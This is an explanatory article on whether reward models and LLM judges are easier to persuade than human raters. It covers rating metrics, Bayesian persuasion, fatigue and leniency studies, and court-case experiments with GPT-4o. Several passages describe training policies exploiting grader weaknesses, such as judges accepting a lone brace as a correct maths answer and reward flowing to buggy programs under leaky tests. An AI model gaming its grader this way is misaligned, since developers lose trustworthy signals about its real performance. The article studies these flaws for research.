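# Are reward models and LLM judges easier or harder to persuade than human raters?

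## What it means to persuade a rater, and how it is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn part of their behavior from a rater's verdicts on their answers. Training makes answers that receive good verdicts more likely. Developers also use such verdicts to compare finished models. The rater may be a person or another AI system, and the verdicts of both can depend on things other than the quality of the answer. To persuade a rater is to change its verdict through the content or wording of what it is shown. Persuasion misleads when it moves the verdict away from the correct one, but a sound argument for a true answer is also persuasion.

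### People, reward models and LLM judges

People were the first raters, and they still do some of the rating. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that it uses crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Preference selection usually means reading two answers to the same question and picking the better one.

Training needs far more verdicts than people can readily supply, so developers collect a limited number of human choices and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is a second model that takes in a question and an answer and returns a score. Training then adjusts the policy (the model whose answers the rater scores) so that its answers score higher. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

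An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score an answer or choose between two. Using its verdicts to train a model with reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In evaluation, researchers tally a judge's choices to calculate one model's win rate over another. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF and RLAIF as the predominant way to train models where nobody can directly check the quality of an output.

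Mathematics and programming allow other checks. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes programs that compare a final answer with a reference, programs that run the response (code against its tests, for example), and language models that judge a response against a reference. Wrong answers can get past all three, but rhetoric has no effect on the first two.

The usual reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a hidden strength, and the observed choices are a noisy reflection of those strengths. The chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If one writes each strength as e raised to a score r, the formula becomes

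P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.8. The sigmoid of the difference, 1.2, is about 0.77, so the model predicts a 77% chance that a person would choose A. If adding a compliment to the start of B raises its score from 0.8 to 2.3, the difference becomes −0.3 and the predicted chance falls to 43%, which makes B the predicted choice.

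Fitting a reward model means adjusting its scores until the answers people chose tend to score higher than those they rejected. The procedure doesn't record why people chose as they did. If they leaned towards longer answers, for good reasons or bad, the model can reward length by itself. A reward model may in this way pick up a human weakness and possibly amplify it.

### Selected evidence, unchecked claims and empty cues

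Someone who wants a particular verdict can select true evidence, make claims the rater cannot check, or add cues that have no bearing on quality. Real messages mix all three, but it is useful to distinguish them because only being swayed by the third clearly shows a fault in the rater.

The economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that selection alone can persuade a perfect reasoner. In its example, a prosecutor and a judge both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two errors equally bad, so the judge convicts once the probability of guilt reaches 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate (which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order), but must by law report the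 results fully and honestly.

With no investigation, the judge acquits everybody. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions from a less precise investigation, one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Among 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 70 innocent, the result is "guilty" for all 30 of the guilty and for 30 of the innocent. A judge who sees that result knows that half of such defendants are guilty, which is just enough to convict, so the conviction rate is 60%.

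No investigation can get the judge to convict in more than 60% of cases. Evidence can raise the judge's belief in some cases and lower it in others, but the average over all cases has to stay at the starting value of 0.3. The judge convicts only when that belief is at least 0.5, so convicting in more than 60% of cases would push the average above 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

The judge in this story reasons correctly and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to convict, yet still convicts 30 of 70 innocent people. The judge is also right in 70 cases out of 100, exactly as often as with no investigation. Someone who counted only the wrongful convictions would wrongly call this judge gullible. A rater can therefore be susceptible to persuasion without being irrational. Before blaming a rater for a false verdict, one has to ask what verdict the best possible use of the same material would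 have produced.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's result depends on the rule that the prosecutor cannot distort or conceal a finding. Without that rule, a speaker can simply assert, "I checked this against the official figures." How much weight the claim deserves depends on how often the speaker would make it if it were false. If the speaker would make it either way, it carries no information, and a rational rater ignores it. But a rater often doesn't know what kind of speaker it is dealing with, so some trust is reasonable. Access to the source text, a calculator or a search engine protects a rater from false claims at least as much as good judgment does.

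In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolate cues by rewriting answers. They start with an ordinary answer, such as one about the health benefits of exercise, and have a language model write a version with more of one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. The model then rewrites that version to reverse the change, so both answers in the pair are model rewrites and differ mainly in that feature. A rater that regularly picks the version with more of the feature is responding to the feature.

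*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies LLM judges that mark a mathematics answer as correct when it consists only of a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". A human rater would probably reject both.

People can sometimes disagree about whether a feature affects quality. A list can be easier to read than a paragraph, and a specialist may want the jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore don't count every preference for the altered version as an error. They use the rate at which humans prefer it as the baseline.

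### Measuring the effect

When the truth is known, the simplest measure is the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that a rater accepts as correct. The *true positive rate* is the share of right answers that the rater accepts. Youden's index, or J, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect rater, 0 for one that does no better than chance, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

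Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can hide what matters most about persuasion. The two invented raters below each graded 100 right and 100 wrong answers.

| | Lenient rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 95 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 35 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 35% | 5% |
| True positive rate minus false positive rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |

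The lenient rater accepts seven times as many wrong answers, but its accuracy and J are the same as the other rater's. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that the average of a rater's success rates on right and wrong answers always equals (J + 1)/2. When half the answers are right and half are wrong, that average is the accuracy, so raters with equal accuracy must have equal J.

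Accuracy depends on the share of answers that are right. If only 100 answers in 1,000 are right, the lenient rater's accuracy drops to 68% and the strict rater's rises to 92%, though neither behaves differently. Collot and colleagues give a real case in which two judges looked for policy violations that made up 8.3% of the material. Judge A had the higher J (0.61 against 0.49) and judge B the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), so choosing by accuracy would have favored the judge that was worse at telling violations from other material. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by J or the average equivalent to it. The narrower question of who believes falsehoods also requires the false positive rate.

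Even then, a high false positive rate is not yet evidence of persuasion, because a lenient rater may accept many falsehoods without being persuaded. To find the effect of a message, researchers compare verdicts with and without it, ideally on the same cases or on cases assigned at random. The *shift towards the manipulated side* is the difference, counted as positive when verdicts move the way the message pushes. Suppose a clever argument raises the lenient rater's false positive rate from 35% to 40% and the strict rater's from 5% to 30%. The argument has moved the strict rater five times as far, by 25 percentage points compared with 5, although the lenient rater still accepts more falsehoods.

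Opinions have no correct answer to score against, so researchers can measure only how far a rater's stance shifts. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) applies the Bayesian framework to language models. One model argues for a claim, another rates its own stance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and the "persuasion gain" is the change in that rating. A large gain shows that the second model can be persuaded, but not that its new stance is worse than its old one.

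For cues, the measure is the *skew rate*, which is how often a rater prefers the version with the added feature. A rater indifferent to the feature should have a skew rate near 50%. Bharadwaj and colleagues also report miscalibration, which is how often a model's choice conflicts with the majority choice of three people. Miscalibration counts every disagreement against the model, so it cannot reveal cases where the feature misled the people instead. The skew rate leaves that possibility open because it can be computed for each rater separately.

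### A fixed message and a trained one

All the measures so far use messages that are fixed before the rater sees them. An experimenter writes a flattering answer, shows it to people and to models, and counts how often it persuades each. During training, however, the policy's answers keep changing in response to the rater's verdicts. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies trained for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, so a full run included more than a million graded answers. If the policy happens to find a weakness in the rater early on, it can keep exploiting it for the rest of the run.

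Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what should happen when the grader makes mistakes. They analyze a common training method in which the policy writes a group of answers to one question and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer. In their simplest model it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/s) × p²(1 − p)²,

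where η is the learning rate and s the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J settles the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out, and the grader's errors merely slow the process down. If J is below zero, wrong answers take over. At exactly zero the policy drifts. By this reckoning the lenient and the strict rater in the table, both with a J of 0.60, would both make good teachers.

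The reassurance holds only if the rater is about equally likely to accept any wrong answer, but real raters accept some kinds of wrong answers more readily than others. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports on models that learned to program with imperfect software tests as the grader. On average, wrong programs did not become more common, much as Rad and colleagues predict. But in one run, close to half of the reward mistakenly given to wrong programs went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that one could have identified in advance.

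A judge's blind spot matters in training only if the policy produces answers that exploit it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply how often the policy produces a pattern by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose that, of 1,000 answers from a policy, 40 contain trick X, which the judge accepts half the time, and five contain trick Y, which it accepts nine times in ten. X is rewarded 20 times and Y four or five times, so training will probably reinforce X first, although a tester who showed the judge each trick directly would report Y as the graver flaw. Lyu and colleagues also compared two judges and found that policies exploited the more accurate one more often, which the same reasoning helps to explain. Liu and colleagues likewise found that their judges' scores on a fixed test set did not accurately reflect how well the judges worked in training.

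So a rater can resist every message in a fixed test and still be persuaded by a policy trained against it, and the reverse can also happen. This difference also makes it hard to compare people with machines. Asking people for a million verdicts while a policy adapts to them step by step would be extremely expensive, and in ordinary RLHF the policy adapts to a reward model that stands in for them. A result about training against a machine therefore has no readily available human equivalent, and it isn't directly comparable to a result about people reading a fixed text.

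### What a fair comparison holds equal

If one rater turns out more persuadable than another, the cause may be the conditions they worked under. Both should have the same question, answers and supporting documents, and comparable time, though a person may tire over a long session. Prior knowledge matters a great deal, because a rater that already knows the answer is hard to talk out of it, and a language model may have seen the question during training. Tools matter for the same reason, since they can let a rater look up the answer.

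Comparing models with people takes care, as an example from outside persuasion shows. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compared models with 57 people on a task of designing RNA sequences. The people were told to spend no more than two to three hours, and the models had a two-hour budget for using tools. In another condition, the models also received eight reports from earlier attempts, with scores, and a much larger budget. Anthropic described that condition as "not directly comparable" to the human baseline, because the people had seen no earlier attempts.

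Studies seldom match the procedures for human and model raters so closely. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, people recruited online read both answers side by side, could declare a tie, and had to write down a reason. A reward model scores each answer separately and gives no reasons. The human verdict was also the majority of three judgments, which reduces the effect of individual lapses. These differences don't invalidate the comparison, but they could explain some of the gap between people and models.

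The number of attempts can reverse the ranking of which models are easier to persuade. Cheng and You had DeepSeek-R1 try to persuade several models. After one round of argument, Llama-3.1-8B had moved by 0.23 points on average and Qwen2.5-7B by 0.71, so Llama seemed harder to persuade. In the three-round setting, Llama moved by 1.27 points and Qwen by 1.06.

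## Fatigue, mood and leniency in human and machine ratings

Much of the case for machine raters rests on consistency rather than intelligence. A person who grades 300 answers in a day gets tired, may start to hurry, and may feel awkward about giving low marks. A language model that receives each answer in a separate request processes the 300th the same way as the first, because nothing carries over between requests. If people's verdicts depend heavily on the time of day or on who will be upset, a machine rater could be harder to sway even when it understands the answers less well.

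Tiredness can change a rater's verdicts for reasons unrelated to quality, and a tired rater may rely more on cues such as length. This isn't itself persuasion, since nobody has said anything to the rater. Awkwardness is closer to persuasion, because a single sentence about how a rating will affect someone can change the rating.

### When a rating costs someone money

Kusterer and Sliwka (2023) measured this kind of leniency in *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*. They hired 780 people on Amazon MTurk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to type out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages with time limits of 17 to 25 seconds. A second group acted as supervisors. Each rated one worker from 0 to 100, and the rating was supposed to match the percentage of images the worker got right. Most supervisors saw the worker's result on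 only one of the ten pages, along with the average for all workers (42.5%) and a chart of the distribution.

One page is weak evidence of a worker's accuracy, because the page may have had a short time limit or the worker may have briefly done worse than usual. A sensible supervisor who sees three correct answers out of ten will estimate the worker's accuracy at somewhat more than 30%, since most workers do better than that.

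Some supervisors knew that their rating would set the worker's bonus, at two cents per point, paid by the experimenters and not the supervisors. They gave an average rating of 51.5, when their workers' true average was 42.8. Supervisors whose ratings set no bonus gave an average of 43.2, close to their workers' true average of 42.6. Among supervisors who had seen equally good pages, the bonus raised ratings by 9.7 points.

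Kusterer and Sliwka had predicted this with a model in which a supervisor weighs accuracy against the worker's interests:

rating = best estimate + c × (B + h) / (a + m).

Here c is how much the supervisor cares about the worker's gain, B is the bonus per rating point, and h is the pleasure the worker takes in a higher rating. The variable a is the supervisor's own wish to be accurate, and m is any financial penalty for inaccuracy. The added term doesn't depend on how well the worker did, so a bonus should raise good and bad workers' ratings by the same amount, and the data fit that prediction. A penalty for inaccuracy should shrink the effect. In one version of the experiment, inflating a rating by ten points cost the supervisor about four cents on average and earned the worker 20 cents, and that small penalty removed about two-thirds of the leniency.

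The role of kindness was more complicated than the formula implies. Supervisors who gave away more in a separate set of money-sharing choices did not respond more strongly to the bonus, but they spent longer on their ratings, which were more accurate on average.

*When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) gave the same task to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model. The prompt contained the instructions and figures that the human supervisors had seen, with or without the sentence about the bonus. That sentence changed the model's ratings by less than a tenth of a point. The paper's regressions imply the following ratings for a worker with three correct answers out of ten on the visible page.

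| Rater | No bonus | Rating sets a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 35 | 46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36 | 36 |

The model's ratings were also closer than people's to the workers' true scores, by an average of 8.9 points without the bonus and 12.6 points with it. Without the bonus, people's errors arose mostly because they were inconsistent, and two supervisors who saw the same result could give very different ratings. The page score and the bonus together account for about 27% of the variation in people's ratings and more than 99% of the variation in the model's.

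This is good evidence that a machine rater can ignore something that sways people, but the conditions favored the machine. The people in the comparison had no financial reason to be accurate. Among the supervisors whom Kusterer and Sliwka paid for accuracy, the bonus raised ratings by only 3.0 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The task was also nearly pure arithmetic, since there was a correct way to combine one number with a known average. The worker was described only in figures, without the kind of hard-luck story a court might hear, so the experiment didn't test whether the model would resist a plea.

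### Generous marks without a clear standard

With less information, the model gave ratings much like a manager's. Rilke and Sliwka asked GPT-5-mini to rate how the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had performed in 2024. One version of the prompt used a generic scale from "unsatisfactory" (1) to "outstanding" (5). Another told the model to give a 1 to the worst fifth, a 2 to the next fifth, and so on. The table compares the results with ratings that people gave to managers in the US business of a multinational company, which Rilke and Sliwka took from earlier research.

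| Rating | Managers, rated by people | Chief executives, rated by GPT-5-mini on the generic scale | Chief executives, rated by GPT-5-mini in fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 64.0% | 60.6% | 49.3% |
| 4 | 32.8% | 36.8% | 33.6% |
| 5 (highest) | 1.7% | 2.2% | 13.5% |

The model was instructed to sort chief executives into fifths, so 20% of them belonged in the bottom fifth. That gives a way to check the ratings overall, even though nobody can show that "meets expectations" is the wrong rating for a particular executive. The model put 0.2% in the bottom fifth, and only 0.8% when it rated executives in groups of five. Rating in groups spread the ratings out more but also raised the average.

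In a clearer test, GPT-5-mini wrote short job applications at five assigned levels of quality, and a separate instance of the model graded them without being shown the levels. When it graded one application at a time on the generic scale, it gave the lowest mark to only about 1% of the worst applications. That share rose to about 40% when it graded five together, about 50% when it graded them singly but sorted them into fifths, and about 65% with both changes. Overall, grading in fives cut the average gap between mark and assigned level from roughly 0.7 points to 0.5, while sorting into fifths barely changed it. The worst applications were GPT-5-mini's own version of bad ones, which may have made them easy for it to identify.

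The leniency disappeared when Rilke and Sliwka returned to the typists and asked for a rating in fifths. The prompt now included the average and spread of all workers' results, and the model put 22% of workers in the bottom fifth and 22% in the top, even though it rated them one at a time. With the chief executives, it seems to have lacked a standard. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that it instead followed the human writing it had learned from, where public assessments of people tend to be polite. If so, a model can reproduce the lenient ratings of people who feel awkward about being harsh, without feeling awkward itself. They didn't test that explanation, and they tested only one model.

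How much leniency matters depends on how the ratings are used. A rater that adds ten points to every score will pass more bad answers (false positives). But the ten points cancel when the rater compares two answers, and reward models are usually trained on such comparisons. Leniency that varies between raters causes more trouble, because if different people score different answers, an answer's score depends partly on who scored it.

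### Tired judges and tired graders

The best-known evidence that tiredness changes verdicts comes from parole hearings. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) studied 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, who each heard 14 to 35 cases a day. Two meal breaks divided the day into three sessions. The judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions wore the judges down until they took the easier option of leaving things as they were. Refusals did seem to be easier, taking 5.2 minutes on average compared with 7.4 for rulings in the prisoner's favor.

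Critics proposed other explanations for such a large fall. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and reported that prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, usually went last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they allowed for legal representation, but Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether it remained as large.

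Glöckner's own objection is statistical. A judge who never tires, hears cases in random order and decides each one correctly would still make fewer favorable rulings late in a session if the judge won't start a case that looks too long to finish before lunch. Favorable rulings take longer, so the judge would postpone those cases more often. In Glöckner's simulation, with five minutes left, 12% of the favorable cases would still fit into the session, compared with 46% of the unfavorable ones. Since 36% of all cases are favorable, only about 13% of the cases that still fit would end in a favorable ruling. The postponed case then opens the next session, which raises the share of favorable rulings at its start.

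Glöckner estimated that this effect could explain a fall of 15 to 45 percentage points, depending largely on how well judges can guess the length of the next case. The recorded fall was about 65 points, so part of it remains unexplained. Glöckner also noted that laboratory studies of mental depletion find small effects or none. A replication across 23 laboratories found an effect close to zero.

Newer data from the same parole system point to a smaller effect. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 804 newly collected rulings. Two members of the original team worked on the paper. The share of prisoners who won release fell from 60% to around 30% as judges got further from their last break. The pattern held among prisoners with lawyers and among those without, and the paper found little sign that the way judges planned their sessions was the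 main cause. Later cases probably do fare worse, but by perhaps half as much as the famous figures suggest. It is still unclear whether the reason is fatigue, hunger or mood.

A parole judge also has an easy default, which someone grading an essay lacks. The largest body of evidence on graders comes from *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023). Canvas is software that university instructors use to mark students' work. According to Wang, assignments graded later in the sequence received lower marks, less polite comments and lower-quality grading. As a result, students with surnames from U to Z scored about 0.6 points out of 100 below those from A to E, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet. That effect is much smaller than the one in the parole figures, and it made grades harsher, so fatigue doesn't necessarily make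 raters more lenient.

Studies of people who label text for machine learning are much smaller. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who classified 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral. Over seven batches, the students' agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two of them also began to give the same label many times in a row, possibly without much thought. The drop in agreement and the repeated labels both look like effects of fatigue.

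But the later batches overlapped with tests and assignment deadlines, and the students spread their work over more and more days. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labeled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Students working side by side may sometimes have talked, which would have inflated the early agreement. Hurrying doesn't seem to explain the decline. The typical time per label dropped from about 20 seconds to under nine, but most of that drop came before agreement collapsed, and the students had spent no less time on the tweets they disagreed on. Hurrying might still matter when raters have only a few minutes for a hard question.

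Other labelers have held steady. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, two annotators marked which sentences annoyed them. The share they marked stayed mostly flat within each batch. One annotator's share rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labeled on different days, which might reflect mood, a changed standard or something else. The researchers also hid 80 repeated items in the data. The annotators gave the same label the second time on 61 and 67 of them, or roughly four-fifths. For one annotator, changes towards "annoying" and away from it were almost equally common.

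Mood is harder to study, and *Who and What?* (2026) names it as an influence that researchers may have no practical, reliable way to measure. One crowd worker interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) described being irritated some days by "how sensitive the whole world is" and then marking a borderline tweet as acceptable. Another found labeling hate speech so exhausting that they needed a break every half hour or so. Both are self-reports, with no measurements to support them. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, proposed assigning work according to annotators' mood and fatigue, but tested the idea on simulated annotators.

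None of these people were choosing the better of two chatbot answers, and there is little direct evidence on how fatigue or mood affects that kind of labeling. Tired people probably label less consistently, but these studies don't support an estimate of how much worse their preferences become.

### What models have in place of bad days

A model's verdict can also change for reasons unrelated to the answer, including what else is in the prompt. When Rilke and Sliwka replaced the generic scale with fifths, the share of typists who received the middle mark dropped from 56.5% to 15.8%. Some of that change is appropriate because the two scales measure different things. A mark is harder to defend when it depends on which other items happen to be in the prompt. On the same scale of fifths, the same job application scored about half a point lower on average in a group of five than alone, but chief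 executives scored slightly higher in groups.

People are also affected by how a question is presented. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) compared five designs of a form for labeling tweets and found that the design affected how many tweets people marked as hateful or offensive. With a model, though, a developer can rewrite the prompt and have every item graded again the same day.

An LLM judge's choice between two answers can also depend on which one it reads first. Evaluators can check for this by asking twice, with the answers swapped the second time. If the judge picks whichever answer came first both times, its choice depended on position, and the evaluator can record a tie. With human raters, showing the answers in random order keeps a similar habit from favoring either one.

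Sampling can also make a language model's ratings vary. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software usually draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. This hardly mattered in the typing task, because the page score almost completely determined GPT-5-mini's rating. Sampling probably matters more when two answers are close in quality and the model assigns each verdict a substantial probability.

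### Errors that average out and errors that repeat

Random errors are the easiest to remove. If n raters judge the same thing, and their individual errors are independent, then the expected squared error of their average is

b² + σ²/n,

where b is the error they all share and σ² is the variance of their individual errors around it. More raters shrink the second term but leave the first untouched.

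Kusterer and Sliwka's figures imply that supervisors' ratings of workers with the same page score had a standard deviation of about 22 points. Averaging the ratings of 25 supervisors would cut that to 4.4 points, and averaging 100 would cut it to 2.2. Averaging would not reduce the 9.7 points of leniency from the bonus, however many supervisors were included, because they tended to err in the same direction. Majority voting also reduces independent errors. If people independently choose the worse of two answers 20% of the time, the majority in a group of three will choose it about 10% of the time, and the majority in a group of 11 about 1%.

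Averaging 25 ratings from one model reduces only the random variation from sampling. If the model gives confident-sounding answers ten points too many, it will tend to do so on every run, and the average will be ten points too high. A panel of different models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes, but models trained on much of the same text may share many mistakes.

A policy in training can exploit an error that a fixed model repeats, and it can exploit a taste or bias that human raters share in the same way. One tired rater's mistakes are too irregular to exploit. A reward model fitted to many raters' choices will tend to keep their shared tastes and biases and average out those individual mistakes.

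## A sympathetic defendant before federal judges and GPT-4o

Rilke and Sliwka's prompt mentioned a bonus but told no personal story that might move a rater to pity or anger. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, a court case that did. The case came from Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, who had put it to 31 US federal judges and found that they treated a likeable defendant more leniently than an unpleasant one. GPT-4o did not. Nor did the 91 American law students who decided the case for Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*

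### Two defendants and two precedents

Spamann and Klöhn adapted a real appeal from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant was the most senior officer in a neighboring country's army. He had arranged ammunition, fuel and officers' salaries for an armed group in Bosnia, knowing that it was killing civilians, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The appeal depended only on whether the law of aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at a crime. Both sides agreed that his help was not, so if the law had this requirement, he had to go free.

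Each judge randomly received one of two versions of the defendant and one of two earlier, nonbinding rulings by the same appeals court. Ante Horvat, a Croat, had expressed deep regret at the bloodshed and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, had mocked the tribunal and told it that his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. One ruling rejected the requirement of specific direction after a long review of the law, which favored affirming the conviction. The other included specific direction in a passing definition of aiding and abetting, which favored reversing it.

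A general's regrets can't change what a statute means, so sympathy should have no effect on the verdict. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging Around the World?*, note that such details may count in sentencing, but this appeal concerned only guilt. Posner and Saran are less sure that the details are irrelevant, because a judge could take remorse as a sign that the defendant lacked the guilty state of mind the crime requires. That objection seems weak here, because the agreed facts stated that both men knew about the crimes, and neither the judges nor GPT-4o made the argument. Nobody can prove which reading of the law is right, but the same reading has to apply to both men, so the law doesn't explain any difference in how often judges with the same precedent convict them.

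Sympathy may not explain the difference, because the two versions also differed in nationality and politics. Horvat had learned of the crimes partly through meetings with NATO, where he was helping to enforce a no-fly zone against Serbian violations. American judges may have responded to any of these details.

### The verdicts

Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each combination. Their reported differences and regressions imply the following rates of affirming the conviction.

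| Defendant and precedent | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, precedent for affirming | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent for affirming | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic, precedent for reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent for reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Across both precedents, the judges affirmed the conviction 56% of the time for the sympathetic defendant and 93% for the unsympathetic one. The students affirmed it 77% of the time for either defendant. GPT-4o affirmed it in 90% of runs for the sympathetic defendant and 84% for the unsympathetic one. This small difference could be due to chance, and it is the opposite of what sympathy would produce. GPT-4o differed most from the judges in the first row, where it affirmed in all 25 runs, 60 percentage points more often than the judges.

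GPT-4o and the students also followed the precedent more closely than the judges did. GPT-4o affirmed in 98% of runs when the precedent favored affirming and in 76% when it favored reversing. The judges affirmed less often when the precedent favored affirming (65%) than when it favored reversing (86%). GPT-4o and the students were closer to what legal scholars call *formalism*, in which a judge decides by applying legal rules and authorities. *Realism* is the view that judges also respond to policy, morality and their own psychology, and some realists think they should.

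Nobody in any of the three groups gave sympathy as a reason. In Spamann and Klöhn's *Online Appendix*, which reproduces the judges' explanations, one judge who affirmed Horvat's conviction mentioned his remorse only to dismiss it. The other judges wrote about the statute, the precedents and the facts of the general's support. Their explanations did not reveal that the defendant's character mattered. The law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had predicted that the precedent would have a stronger effect than the defendant's character.

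### A gap that rests on a few judges

Almost all of the judges' leniency comes from the first two rows of the table. With the precedent for reversing, they affirmed at nearly the same rate for both defendants. With the precedent for affirming, they affirmed 40% of the time for the sympathetic defendant and 100% of the time for the other. But fewer than 20 judges saw that precedent, and only about ten of them had the sympathetic defendant, so one different vote would have changed the 40% by about 10 percentage points.

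Posner and Saran call one result from the same ten or so judges anomalous. The judges affirmed the sympathetic defendant's conviction about twice as often when the precedent favored reversing as when it favored affirming. Sympathy can't explain that, since the defendant was the same, and it is hard to think of a legal reason for it. Several judges set aside the precedent for reversing because it mentioned specific direction only in passing. That was reasonable, but it would explain only why the precedent had no effect, not why it had the opposite effect. Chance is the most likely explanation. If chance made the 40% affirmance rate under the affirming precedent too low, it also exaggerated the judges' sympathy and GPT-4o's 60-point lead, because both depend on that figure. Posner and Saran's regression puts the judges' sympathy effect at 35 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to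 61.

The judges also had only 50 minutes to decide an unfamiliar kind of case, with a trial judgment of about 164,000 words that they could only sample. One wrote that there had not been enough time to form a judgment. Another deferred to the trial court for lack of time and added that a normal review might have led to a completely different outcome. Three judges seem to have entered the wrong verdict, since they voted to reverse and then explained why the conviction should stand. Posner and Saran used a corrected version of the data. They looked for contradictions between GPT-4o's verdicts and its explanations and found none.

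Larger experiments suggest that sympathy has a smaller effect on judges. Spamann and colleagues gave the appeal to 299 judges in seven countries. They upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction nine percentage points more often than the sympathetic one's, and a gap that large could arise by chance about 6% of the time. The 299 included the American group, so the gap among the other judges was probably even smaller. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car-accident case, varied how sympathetic the parties were, and found no evidence that this affected the judges' decisions.

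Spamann and colleagues cite earlier experiments showing that sympathy for a party does affect judges, including *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015). So judges probably respond to sympathy in some cases, but the American figures are not a reliable measure of how much.

When Posner and Saran gave language models the car-accident case, most of the models followed the law and ignored sympathy. The human judges had shown no clear response to the law or to sympathy. In this case, models and judges differed in how closely they followed the law, but neither group was easier to sway with a sympathetic litigant.

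### One model run 100 times

The table also compares two different kinds of variation. The judges were 31 people with different careers and opinions. GPT-4o's 100 runs came from one model, and its verdicts varied within a combination only because of random sampling. Posner and Saran describe the comparison as "not apples to apples". When they repeated the experiment with the same settings, 24 of the 100 verdicts changed, though the overall pattern held. More runs would measure GPT-4o more precisely but would not show how other models decide. Fifty runs per defendant would usually miss an effect as small as the nine points found among the 299 judges.

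GPT-4o didn't read quite the same material as the judges, because the trial judgment and the precedents were too long for it. Posner and Saran had it summarize them and decide from the summaries. They suggest that the summaries may have removed the subtle details that made a defendant sympathetic. But by their own account, those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the two sides' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. The details therefore made up a larger share of what it read once the long documents were shortened. The summaries could instead have made the precedent easier to follow, since a short statement of a ruling is clearer than tens of thousands of words of legal argument.

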